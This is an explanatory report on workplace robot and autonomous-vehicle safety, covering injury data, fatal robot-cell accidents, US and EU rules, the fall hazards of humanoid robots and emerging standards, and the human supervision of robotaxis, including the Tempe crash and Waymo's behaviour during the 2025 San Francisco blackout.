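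Nonfatal injuries differ from fatal ones. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders and colleagues, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that employers sent to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, which resulted in 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which resulted in 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. A scanner that detects a standing person may miss a hand, so Sanders and colleagues call for systems that can detect individual limbs.

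*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers milder injuries. About 85% of its 1,076 claims involved a week or less off work. At least 202 claims involved a robot without power, so switching it off would not have prevented them. People also strain their backs lifting parts and fall while working around robots. Falls, slips and trips made up 11% of claims but 30% of the cost, which is a good reason to include ladders and lifting in the risk assessment.

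Suresh and colleagues classed 76% of the claims as involving collaborative work. The label covered tasks such as welding and material handling, and reviewers applied it to descriptions of one to three sentences, so the figure does not mean that force-limited arms caused most of the injuries. Annual claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that safety standards may have helped. That is plausible, particularly as robots became more common, but Ohio also lost many factory jobs in those years.

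The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health told Claims Journal (2019) that robot injuries lack standard classification codes, so all these counts depend on keyword searches. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" include a death from natural causes. The totals are rough and probably miss cases whose records don't contain the keyword.

Troubleshooting is dangerous because someone has to run the robot to check a repair, so locking off the power can't cover the whole job. On March 29, 2018, a 63-year-old employee entered a robot cell to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the equipment to confirm the repair. According to an OSHA summary reproduced in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, the employee watched two cycles without incident and entered one robot's area during the third. The robot came down on the employee's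 head and pushed it onto a fixture with a probe, which pierced the skull. A closed gate that stops the robot when it opens would have protected the employee during the test.

A gate can also fail to protect a worker inside if someone else can restart the robot. On December 2, 2024, an 18-year-old employee entered an enclosure to clean a sensor, and the entrance sensors stopped the robot as intended. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, a post on a safety blog, reports that a coworker then reset the machine from the control panel without knowing the employee was still inside. The robot killed the employee. The usual protection is for each person who enters to put a personal padlock on the power switch and keep the key, so the machine can't start until everyone has come out.

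Mobile robots create a similar problem, because a technician can switch one off while the others keep moving. In June 2021, an employee was working on a driverless vehicle when a second one approached and broke the employee's leg with its forks, according to the OSHA summary in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*. A repair bay that other vehicles can't enter would remove the hazard. If a vehicle breaks down on its route, the control system should close that stretch to other vehicles before anyone starts work.

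### What American law requires

No federal standard deals specifically with robots, according to the OSHA web page quoted in ISHN's *Friskier robots can be riskier robots*. OSHA relies on general rules for machinery and on the "general duty" in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To prove a violation of this duty, OSHA must show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognized it, that it could cause serious harm, and that there was a feasible remedy.

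The general rules already cover much of the danger in repair work. Employers must guard hazardous moving parts and have a procedure for locking off power during servicing. The lockout rule allows power to be restored for a test only after everyone has left the machine area. It exempts minor, routine adjustments during production if other measures protect the worker. It can be hard to tell whether clearing a jam qualifies for this exemption, so an employer can require a lockout whenever someone's body enters the robot's reach.

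In June 2016, Regina Elsea, 20, and three coworkers entered a robot cell at Ajin USA, a car parts supplier in Alabama, to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted and crushed Elsea. OSHA found that Ajin had no procedures to prevent machines from starting up during maintenance, Claims Journal (2016) reported, and the company and two staffing agencies faced more than $2.5 million in penalties. In 2020 Ajin pleaded guilty in a criminal case and was ordered to pay $1.5 million in fines and restitution, according to The Star's *Robot crushes 20-year-old worker to death at car parts supplier's facility* (2023). The rule on locking off power already applied, so the lack of a robot standard did not prevent the case.

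Voluntary standards matter more for hazards that the general rules don't cover, such as a force limit set too high. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the 2025 US version of ISO 10218 adds a part for companies that use robots. OSHA can cite a standard like this as evidence that an industry recognizes a hazard, though the standard is not law. This lets the technical rules change faster than federal regulation usually does. But the full document is 403 pages long, and a small employer may not learn what it should have done until an inspector arrives after an accident.

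### The EU Machinery Regulation

European Union law puts more of the burden on the manufacturer. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace a 2006 directive on January 20, 2027. Manufacturers must show that a machine meets essential health and safety requirements before they sell it. An employer that builds a robot cell for its own use counts as a manufacturer. National governments can add rules to protect workers who use the machine, as long as those rules don't lead to design changes that conflict with the Regulation.

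Whoever makes a later change to a robot can also take on a manufacturer's duties if the change is a "substantial modification". This is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't plan, that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and that requires certain further protection, such as new guards that require changes to the safety controls. A software update could qualify, but many changes that call for a new workplace risk assessment, such as moving a bench, would not.

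The Regulation also sets stricter checks for some categories of machine. The European Commission chooses these categories by considering factors such as severity, exposure and the chance of avoiding harm, much as an employer does for a single robot. Systems that use self-evolving machine learning to perform a safety function are on the strictest list, so an outside body must assess them. The Regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor them from a distance.

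Until July 2026, the detailed high-risk rules of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, were also due to apply to AI that performs a safety function in a machine. Regulation 2026/1744, the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved machinery to a different section of the Act's list of product laws, so only a few of the Act's articles now apply directly to such systems. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational risk organization EUROGIP, explains that the Commission must write the relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act by August 2, 2028. Until then, makers can use standards developed for the AI Act to help show that they comply.

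A camera system can stop a robot arm when it recognizes a person. Under the earlier plan, the maker of such a system would have had to meet both the machinery rules and the AI Act's rules on matters such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements will apply in full, but the new AI requirements may not take effect for another year and a half. Software that only improves efficiency, for example by choosing the order in which an arm picks up parts, doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone.

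Machine makers had objected that two sets of rules for the same component would duplicate tests and paperwork. EU lawmakers said they made the change partly to avoid overlaps and conflicting interpretations. The European Trade Union Confederation has criticized the EU's broader effort to simplify its laws as deregulation that could weaken protections for workers. EUROGIP notes that the stated aim is to reorganize the obligations rather than remove them, but that the effect will depend on the delegated act.

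The industry has a good argument for a single assessment, because the harm a camera's mistake can cause depends on the robot's speed, braking and reach. The unions' concern is strongest on training data, which traditional machinery rules were not written to address. A camera system might recognize nearly everyone who walks toward the robot and still miss a technician crouching behind it to clean a sensor. The delegated act should require makers to show that they trained and tested the system on people in such positions.

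## Humanoids and other robots that fall when power is cut

A two-legged robot falls over when its power is cut, because its motors have to correct its balance many times a second. A machine about as heavy as an adult can then land on whoever is next to it. Cutting the power does make most factory machines safe. A driverless cart brakes to a halt, and spring-loaded brakes hold a robot arm's joints in place.

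A legged robot can still fall if its joints lock when power is cut, and because it topples with its legs straight, it can hit someone a body length away. If its legs go limp instead, it folds at the knees and lands near where it stood. Robots that balance on two wheels also fall without power. A humanoid on a wide four-wheeled base avoids most of the danger, so an employer with flat floors should consider whether the job needs legs.

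### The energy of a fall

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports the findings of a study group at the IEEE, an international engineers' association. The group collected data on more than 160 humanoid models, which averaged 163 cm in height and 66 kg in weight.

If a 70 kg robot falls from standing and its center of mass drops 0.8 m, the fall releases about 550 joules (mass × gravity × height, or 70 × 9.81 × 0.8). The same robot walking at 1 m/s has 35 joules of kinetic energy. If it is 1.6 m tall and topples without bending, its head hits the floor at nearly 7 m/s (15 mph).

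The contact limits for robot arms allow far less energy than a fall releases. In the earlier forearm example, the tissue absorbs about 1.3 joules at the limit. Much of a fall's energy would go into the floor and the robot's own frame, but even 1% of it is 5.5 joules, more than four times the limit. A glancing blow above the limits might leave only a bruise, but a robot that lands squarely on someone's head could kill them.

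Limits on walking speed do little to reduce the energy of a fall. China's first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on April 1, 2027, recommend a maximum of 0.5 m/s near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). A 70 kg robot moving at that speed has about 9 joules of kinetic energy, but it still releases 550 joules if it falls. The standards also require the robot to measure its own posture at least 200 times a second. E Lei, who works on standards at the Beijing center that led drafting of the motion-control part, said that a robot below that rate can barely move. The requirement is therefore a minimum for walking, and meeting it doesn't show that a robot will stay upright when something breaks.

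### Ways to stop without falling

Machine builders distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop halts the machine but leaves the power on. The general standards for machinery accept only categories 0 and 1 as an emergency stop.

| Response | What it needs | How it can fail |
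|---|---|---|
| Immediate power cut (category 0) | A switch that opens | The robot collapses |
| Kneeling or sitting, then a power cut (category 1) | A second or two of power, working legs and balance control, and clear floor | The fault that triggered the stop is in a leg or the battery |
| Standing still in balance (category 2) | Power and balance control for as long as anyone is near | Someone bumps into the robot, or the battery runs out |
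| A fall zone kept clear of people | A barrier or sensors far enough from the robot | Someone steps in, or the zone moves with the robot into an aisle |

Agility Robotics, the American maker of the two-legged robot Digit, changed the robot's safety system after experience with customers. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, an early version had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot would fall if communication failed. Later versions have an onboard safety controller and make a category 1 stop when they lose contact. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power during such a stop until the robot has halted without falling over.

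A category 1 stop is harder to make reliable than a power cut, because it depends on the battery, motors, sensors and balance software just after one of them may have failed. The robot needs reserve power in case its main battery cuts out, and balance software that can cope with a dead motor. Testers should trigger the stop in the middle of a step, on a ramp and with a full load. Digit 5, the newest model, can carry 50 pounds, about a third of the weight of an average humanoid. Holding a load that heavy out in front shifts the robot's balance considerably.

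Kneeling also takes time, during which a person keeps walking. If the robot needs 0.1 seconds to detect someone and 1.5 seconds to kneel, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.56 m in that time. The robot's own movement before it halts adds 0.6 m, and the reach of its body and load if it falls partway through adds 2 m. The robot would have to react when the person is still about 5.2 m away, compared with 1.19 m in the earlier example of a fixed arm. Kneeling in half a second would cut the distance to about 3.6 m, but a person coming around a blind corner may first appear closer than that.

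Having the robot stand still and keep its balance suits short interruptions, such as a worker crossing an aisle some distance ahead. It is a poor choice when someone has to work beside the robot, because the robot can still fall at any moment.

### Standards in progress

No published ISO standard is written for balancing robots in factories. According to *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a notice of a proposed standard from the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, and neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 13482 fully covers them.

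The proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill that gap. According to ISO, it covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, however many legs, wheels or arms they have. It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it would not cover a humanoid that serves shoppers. It would also not cover a warehouse humanoid whose speed and direction are entirely under a remote operator's control. The draft also leaves out hazards from extreme conditions, such as those in freezers, and from dangerous loads, such as molten metal.

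ISO lists the document at stage 30.20, meaning it has sent a committee draft to its members for comment. Next, the committee must agree, at least 75% of the national members voting must approve a draft, and a final vote must confirm it (ISO, 2026). Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from a company that takes part in the drafting, gives a three-year timeline starting in July 2025, which points to mid-2028. This document, Part 1, covers the robot. Employers may wait longer for the part they need most, a separate Part 2 that ISO plans to develop on installing the robot at a site.

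European manufacturers have less time because the EU's Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, whether or not a standard for balancing robots exists by then. DIN, the German standards body, plans to adopt the ISO document as a European and German standard. Until it does, each manufacturer has to make its own argument that a robot that can collapse meets the regulation's general safety requirements.

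The US standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08, partly addresses these machines. *New U.S. Standard Sets the Bar for Industrial Mobile Robot Safety*, an announcement from the International Federation of Robotics, included legged machines in the planned scope, provided that the site restricts public access and can train the people who meet the robots. The first part of the standard dates from 2020, and ANSI reaffirmed it in 2026 without technical changes. It gives employers a method for assessing mobile robots but does not provide tests of falling. Agility is helping to write TR R15.108, an American technical report on balancing robots.

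On December 2, 2026, China's industry ministry announced a one-week comment period on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including one on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*). These are plans to write standards, so they don't yet set requirements for how manufacturers handle falls.

### The IEEE study and the NIOSH request

The IEEE group's central finding was that stability is the "critical bottleneck" for humanoid safety. Prather and Keller write that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when they stop. A humanoid can meet the force limits for contact and still injure someone by tipping over. The group concluded that humanoids need an accepted safety standard before anyone deploys them around the public or untrained people.

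The group proposed separating work on measurement from work on behavior. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards* (Prather), the group's leader assigns performance measurements to bodies such as ASTM, which develops test methods, and the required responses to instability to ISO and ANSI. The split makes sense because a rule such as "the robot must kneel safely" means little until testers agree on how hard to push the robot. But the group's study is a plan for research and standards, and it doesn't give a fall rate that an employer could use. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety and far fewer addressed standards.

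The IEEE study, which had more than 60 contributors, appeared in September 2025. At the time, Prather expected finished standards in another 18 to 36 months, according to *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* (Oitzman, 2025). Oitzman argued that companies could not safely deploy humanoids in close collaboration with people until the standards were finished. Within a year of the study's publication, Agility unveiled a robot for barrier-free work.

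On November 23, 2026, NIOSH, the federal institute that researches workplace safety, asked the public which research on humanoids at work should come first. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the notice contains eight questions and proposes no rules. They include:

- which tasks humanoids could handle
- how their safety benefits and risks compare with those of other robots
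- how they might affect workers' trust and workload
- which hazards deserve the most attention
- which tests or measurements would show how safe they are in realistic working conditions
- which safety controls and design features should have priority.

NIOSH will accept comments until February 22, 2027. Companies that already run humanoids could help most with the question about tests by reporting how many falls, near misses and safety stops they have per hour of operation. They may hesitate, because comments are public and a company that counts every stumble would look worse than one that counts only injuries. NIOSH could reduce that problem by publishing a common definition of a fall.

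### How factories separate people from humanoids

Before launching Digit 5, Agility wrote that every humanoid it had deployed worked behind physical barriers. These barriers are about waist high, according to *Meet your robotic coworker*, McKinsey's interview with the company. A barrier this high keeps people from walking in, but it may not contain a falling robot. If an average humanoid stands against a barrier 1 m high and topples over it, the top 60 cm of its body can land on the other side, along with its arms and whatever it is carrying. The employer should keep the robot well back from the barrier or mark off a strip outside it where nobody walks.

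Barriers take up a lot of floor space. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, said that a warehouse can't put each of 150 robots inside a "10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls" (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). If those dimensions are in feet, the enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet. Barriers also prevent a humanoid from doing the work that best justifies its shape, such as moving between workstations built for people.

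Agility introduced Digit 5 on September 15, 2026. The robot uses sensors and AI software to detect people nearby and stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision. It also gives visual and audible signals before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the robot dropping to its knees as a person rounds a corner. Agility calls this cooperative safety, meaning that people and robots can share a space while staying a safe distance apart. It doesn't mean that someone can safely lean on the robot or work within its reach.

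A demonstration at a corner is useful because the robot has little time to react there, but it can't show how often the robot misses someone who is crouching or carrying a large box. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) makes the similar point that polished demonstrations leave out rare situations.

Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites. Even if none had fallen, the true rate could still be as high as one fall every 21,700 hours, by the rule of three. Showing a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours, the level used earlier for the robot arm, would take 3 million hours without a failure. The usual alternative is to demonstrate reliability part by part, which is difficult for balance software. The 65,000 hours also come mainly from earlier models behind barriers, so they offer little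 evidence about how Digit 5 behaves when people walk past it.

The company has strong financial reasons to remove the barriers. In 2025 it had about $1.8 million in revenue and a $140 million operating loss, and it has about $300 million in multiyear orders. Its safety claims may still be true, but a buyer should ask for the test results behind them.

### Injuries and the Figure lawsuit

There is no good public record of humanoid injuries. The American studies of robot injuries described earlier end in 2022 at the latest, a year before Agility's deployment at Amazon. A low number of reported injuries would also be weak evidence of safety as long as most of the robots work behind barriers.

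The most serious public allegations come from Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the California humanoid maker Figure AI. He sued the company in federal court in Northern California on November 21, 2025, claiming that it dismissed safety concerns in its hurry to bring a robot to market and fired him days after he raised them with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). The complaint describes a malfunctioning robot that cut a quarter-inch-deep gash into a steel refrigerator door. According to Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, Gruendel also alleges that the Figure 02 robot produced more than enough force in testing to fracture a human skull.

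Figure denies the claims. According to The Rundown, the company says it fired Gruendel for poor performance and will fight the case in court. Published reports cover the filing and the denial but no ruling, so neither account should count as established.

The claim about force is plausible, since many factory robots could fracture a skull. The more important dispute is whether Figure controlled that danger and whether it punished an engineer for reporting it. A court could decide the employment claim without determining how safe the robots are. A customer can learn about safety more directly by asking Figure, or any other maker, for its impact measurements, its emergency stop test report and the name of the person who can delay a release on safety grounds.

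### Wait, fence or share

An employer who wants a humanoid before the standard is finished has three options.

Waiting for a standard makes sense if the robot would be useful only among people, or if a wheeled machine could do most of the work in the meantime. The wait will probably be two years or more, and a robot that meets the first edition may still be unsuitable for a particular site.

Fencing the robot off is the best default for now because it keeps people away from both the arms and the fall, and inspectors and integrators already know how to assess a fenced area. Repairs still need special care because a standing humanoid may collapse on the technician when its power is locked off. The robot has to sit, kneel or hang from a stand first. If it has already fallen, staff need a hoist or a cart, because lifting 66 kg by hand can injure their backs.

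**Sharing the space** requires a safety case for the site, with evidence about falls as well as collisions. Suppose a robot falls once every 500 hours and someone is within its reach 2% of the time. If the two are unrelated, it will fall within reach of a person once every 25,000 hours. Ten robots that each work 4,000 hours a year would together have 1.6 such falls a year, which is far too many. The rate could be higher, because a person's approach makes the robot stop suddenly, and a sudden stop can make it fall.

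An employer can test this before taking down the fence. The robots would work inside it with their person detection on while staff walk past outside, and the employer would log every stop, missed detection and fall. Ten robots would complete 40,000 hours in a year. If none of them fell, the employer could rule out an average of more than three falls a year among the ten. If someone is within reach 2% of the time, a fall near a person would then happen at most about once every 17 years on average. This estimate holds as long as the log includes enough sudden stops to show that they don't cause falls.

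## Choosing and staffing human supervision

Sensors and automatic stops deal with the hazards that engineers anticipated, but people have to deal with many of the others. Their ability to do so depends on where they are and which controls they have. The table compares five supervision arrangements.

| Supervisor | Controls | Can usually catch in time | Will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Steering and brakes in the vehicle | A missed red light, or a pedestrian the software misjudges | Anything that happens during a long glance away |
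| Attendant nearby | A stop button, and hands to move a small robot | A robot stuck on a curb ramp | A collision that takes less time than reaching the button |
| Remote driver | Steering and brakes over a network | A stalled car that can creep to the curb | A sudden hazard at speed, or a failure that cuts the connection |
| Remote assistant | Answers, suggested paths and new goals | Uncertainty about a dark traffic signal or a parked truck | A mistake the software doesn't detect |
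| Supervisor who can only stop or restart the machine | Stop, start, or move to a safe position | A warehouse cart that has strayed or halted | A problem that needs steering |

Remote assistants are the least likely to catch a dangerous mistake, because they usually get involved only after the car requests help, and a car that has mistaken a person for a signpost won't request it.

Remote staff can also cause failures, as in the Chicago crash where Coco's operator steered a robot through a bus shelter. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned had said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A safety case shouldn't assume that this protection always works, although one incident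 doesn't show how often it fails.

### How far a car travels before a person can act

Waymo told Markey's office that signals take an average of 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and its American staff, and 250 milliseconds for staff overseas. The delay counts twice because the video has to reach the person and the command has to travel back. The table assumes a reaction time of one second for someone already watching the road, and ten seconds for an assistant who has to open a request and understand the scene. Waymo says it doesn't use remote drivers, so those rows only illustrate its network delays.

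| Person | Delay plus reaction | Distance at 25 mph | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive safety driver | 1.0 s | 11 m | 29 m |
| Remote driver in the US | 0.3 + 1.0 s | 15 m | 38 m |
| Remote driver overseas | 0.5 + 1.0 s | 17 m | 44 m |
| Remote assistant in the US | 0.3 + 10 s | 115 m | 299 m |

Braking adds to all of these distances. A remote assistant is therefore no protection against a sudden hazard, however fast the network is.

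Markey's office treats the longer delay to the Philippines as a serious safety risk. It would be one for remote driving, where research cited by the office suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can be dangerous. The argument is weaker for advice to a stopped car, because a pedestrian walks about a foot in 250 milliseconds and the assistant's thinking time matters far more. The office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

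Averages also hide the longest delays. May Mobility reported a typical delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds but a worst case of 500. Tesla lets remote staff drive its cars at up to 10 mph but reported neither a typical nor a worst-case delay. At that speed, a car with Waymo's American delay would travel about 6 m before a remote driver's command took effect. The speed cap is sensible, but nobody can judge whether it is low enough without knowing Tesla's worst-case delay.

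Some of Waymo's American staff can prompt a stopped car to move a short distance at 2 mph to get out of a lane, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). As of February 2026, they had done this only in training.

### Watching for rare failures

A safety driver is the strongest safeguard in the table only while paying attention, and people are bad at watching for rare events. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment in which servicemen watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps. They had to press a key whenever the pointer made a double step, which happened twelve times each half hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and did no better for the rest of the two-hour session.

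Watching a road is more interesting than watching a dial, so those percentages don't transfer directly to driving. But a safety driver may have far less to respond to. If a car needs the driver to intervene once every 20,000 miles and averages 20 mph, a driver who works 2,000 hours a year will face two such events in that time. As the software improves, the driver gets less practice and has more reason to trust it.

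Someone who has stopped watching also needs time to take back control. In a study published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph. After a prompt to take over, the median driver needed 4.6 seconds (about 140 m at that speed) if only monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds (about 190 m) if reading. The slowest driver took nearly 26 seconds (about 800 m). There was no emergency, so these aren't braking times, but a company that plans its handovers around the median will allow too little time for half of its drivers.

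Drivers supervising an automated car can watch the road and still fail to prevent a crash. In a 2018 study by Trent Victor and colleagues, 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about 30 minutes before it failed to respond to an obstacle. Twenty-one of them (28%) crashed while looking straight at the obstacle, so a gaze-tracking camera would not have detected a problem. They had been told about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their hands on the wheel, but many apparently expected the car to react.

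#### The Tempe crash

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was travelling at about 43 mph and was more than 100 m away from her. But the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. When it finally identified an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, a feature meant to prevent needless hard braking. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking system that Volvo had built into the car during automated driving.

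The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down at a phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak supervision of its drivers as a contributing factor. Uber had reduced its test crews from two people to one the year before the crash. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Prosecutors had earlier decided not to charge Uber.

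Uber relied on the driver to make up for known limits in the software, but did little to check that the driver was watching. An employer can do more, for example by rotating drivers often, reviewing cabin video, and staging occasional faults on a test track to measure how drivers respond. A second crew member also helps, but the two people are not independent safeguards, because the same boredom can make both inattentive.

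The California DMV now expects a test driver to monitor the road, the vehicle's movements and the driving system. Training must include practice in recovering from dangerous situations and be as thorough as the driver's experience and the maturity of the technology require.

### How many remote assistants a fleet needs

Remote assistants don't have to watch an uneventful road for hours, but a company needs enough of them to answer requests as cars send them. Suppose 1,000 cars each need one minute of help every two hours. This is 1,000 minutes of work every 120 minutes, so about 8 assistants are busy on average.

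Nine assistants could handle the total workload but would often fall behind because requests bunch together. The table uses Erlang C, a standard call-center formula that assumes requests arrive at random and vary in length around the one-minute average.

| Assistants on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait across all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 76% | 68 seconds |
| 10 | 49% | 18 seconds |
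| 12 | 18% | 3 seconds |
| 15 | 3% | Under 1 second |

Adding three assistants cuts the average wait from over a minute to 3 seconds, which is well worth the extra staff if the cars are waiting in traffic.

The formula fails when one event affects the whole fleet. Suppose a power cut leaves 600 of the cars needing two minutes of help each within the same ten minutes. That is 1,200 minutes of work, so the company would need 120 assistants to keep up. With 12, it would take 100 minutes to clear the queue, and the average car would wait about 50. The real delay could be longer, because stopped cars block others, which then need help too.

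Few companies would pay more than 100 people to wait for a blackout. They can train other employees to help at short notice. If a company can gather 40 assistants, they can help 200 cars in ten minutes, but the software in the other 400 has to handle the blackout or park the car without help. The company can also take cars off the road at the first sign of trouble, before requests for help arrive.

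### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the state utilities commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

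The timeline below combines Waymo's account with the city's, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The mayor's text message comes from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars handle them without notable problems |
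| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins returning cars to its depot because its own facilities are losing power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
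| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a crew on its way to a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire truck |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the parking and return of its cars |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | Reports to the city about driverless cars reach their peak |

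During those 11 hours Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA (2026). The same account's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis counts stops, and there were nearly two stops per car.

Waymo argues that the total overstates its effect on traffic because it includes stops with ordinary causes, such as a congested merge. Stanford CIS, a center for internet law and policy, quotes the company as saying that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals. The city agrees that the effects of the blackout and of the cars are hard to separate. But it counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and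 midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transit, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The city thinks its records missed many incidents because its staff had more urgent work than recording them.

At most about 4% of the 1,593 stops would have counted as immobilizations in California's new reports, because in the rest the cars drove on by themselves.

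Emergency dispatchers also had to wait in a queue when they called Waymo's hotline for first responders. Between about 3 p.m. and 8 p.m. they made 31 calls and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile the city was receiving about 40% more 911 calls than usual. Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer such lines within 30 seconds.

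Waymo had some warning. According to SFMTA, dispatchers had also failed to get an effective response from Waymo's hotline on June 8, 2025, in five calls totaling 38 minutes. On the day of the blackout, the company knew about dark signals at noon and about power problems at its own facilities by 3 p.m., but kept carrying passengers for almost an hour after requests surged. Suspending rides at 3 p.m. would have cost some revenue and might have prevented much of the backlog.

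Most of Waymo's technical changes reduce the demand for assistants. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and request fewer confirmations. Smart Cities Dive reported that the company also updated its emergency protocols and training for first responders. Waymo told the city in March 2026 that it had given hotline staff more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first, but it would not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

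These changes should help in another blackout, but they are less certain to help after an earthquake, when cars may meet rubble or fallen wires instead of dark signals. Stanford CIS also points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking each other. Assistants who answer each request separately may waste time on a car that can't move until the one in front does. San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and exercises to test them. A useful exercise would simulate requests from half the fleet on a normal evening shift and measure how long the last car waits.

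### California's rules for remote staff

The 2026 rules in California DMV's testing regulations set stricter requirements for remote drivers than for remote assistants. The DMV also applies these rules to commercial service.

| Requirement | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Individual state permit | Yes | No |
| Driver's license | Valid for the past three years | Valid now |
| Driving record | No more than one violation point, no at-fault crash with an injury or death, and no drunk- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No standard set |
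| Training | Certified for each type of driving task | Certified for each type of request |
| Fatigue | The company must describe how it assesses and reduces the risk | No equivalent requirement |

According to the California State Assembly's overview, remote drivers may have no points on their record, but the adopted text allows one. Remote drivers and remote assistants must both be able to bring the car to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency crews. SFMTA had supported individual permits for remote assistants too, but the final rules only require companies to keep a list of the assistants and the requests each one can handle.

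It makes sense to require more of someone who steers a car remotely than of someone who answers questions about it. The lack of an hours limit for remote drivers of cars is harder to justify, since their work demands just as much attention as driving a truck or taxi. A remote driver of a heavy truck can drive for no more than 11 hours within a 14-hour period. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers in California can drive for no more than 12 hours in a 24-hour period without a six-hour break. California could apply the taxi limit to remote drivers of cars.

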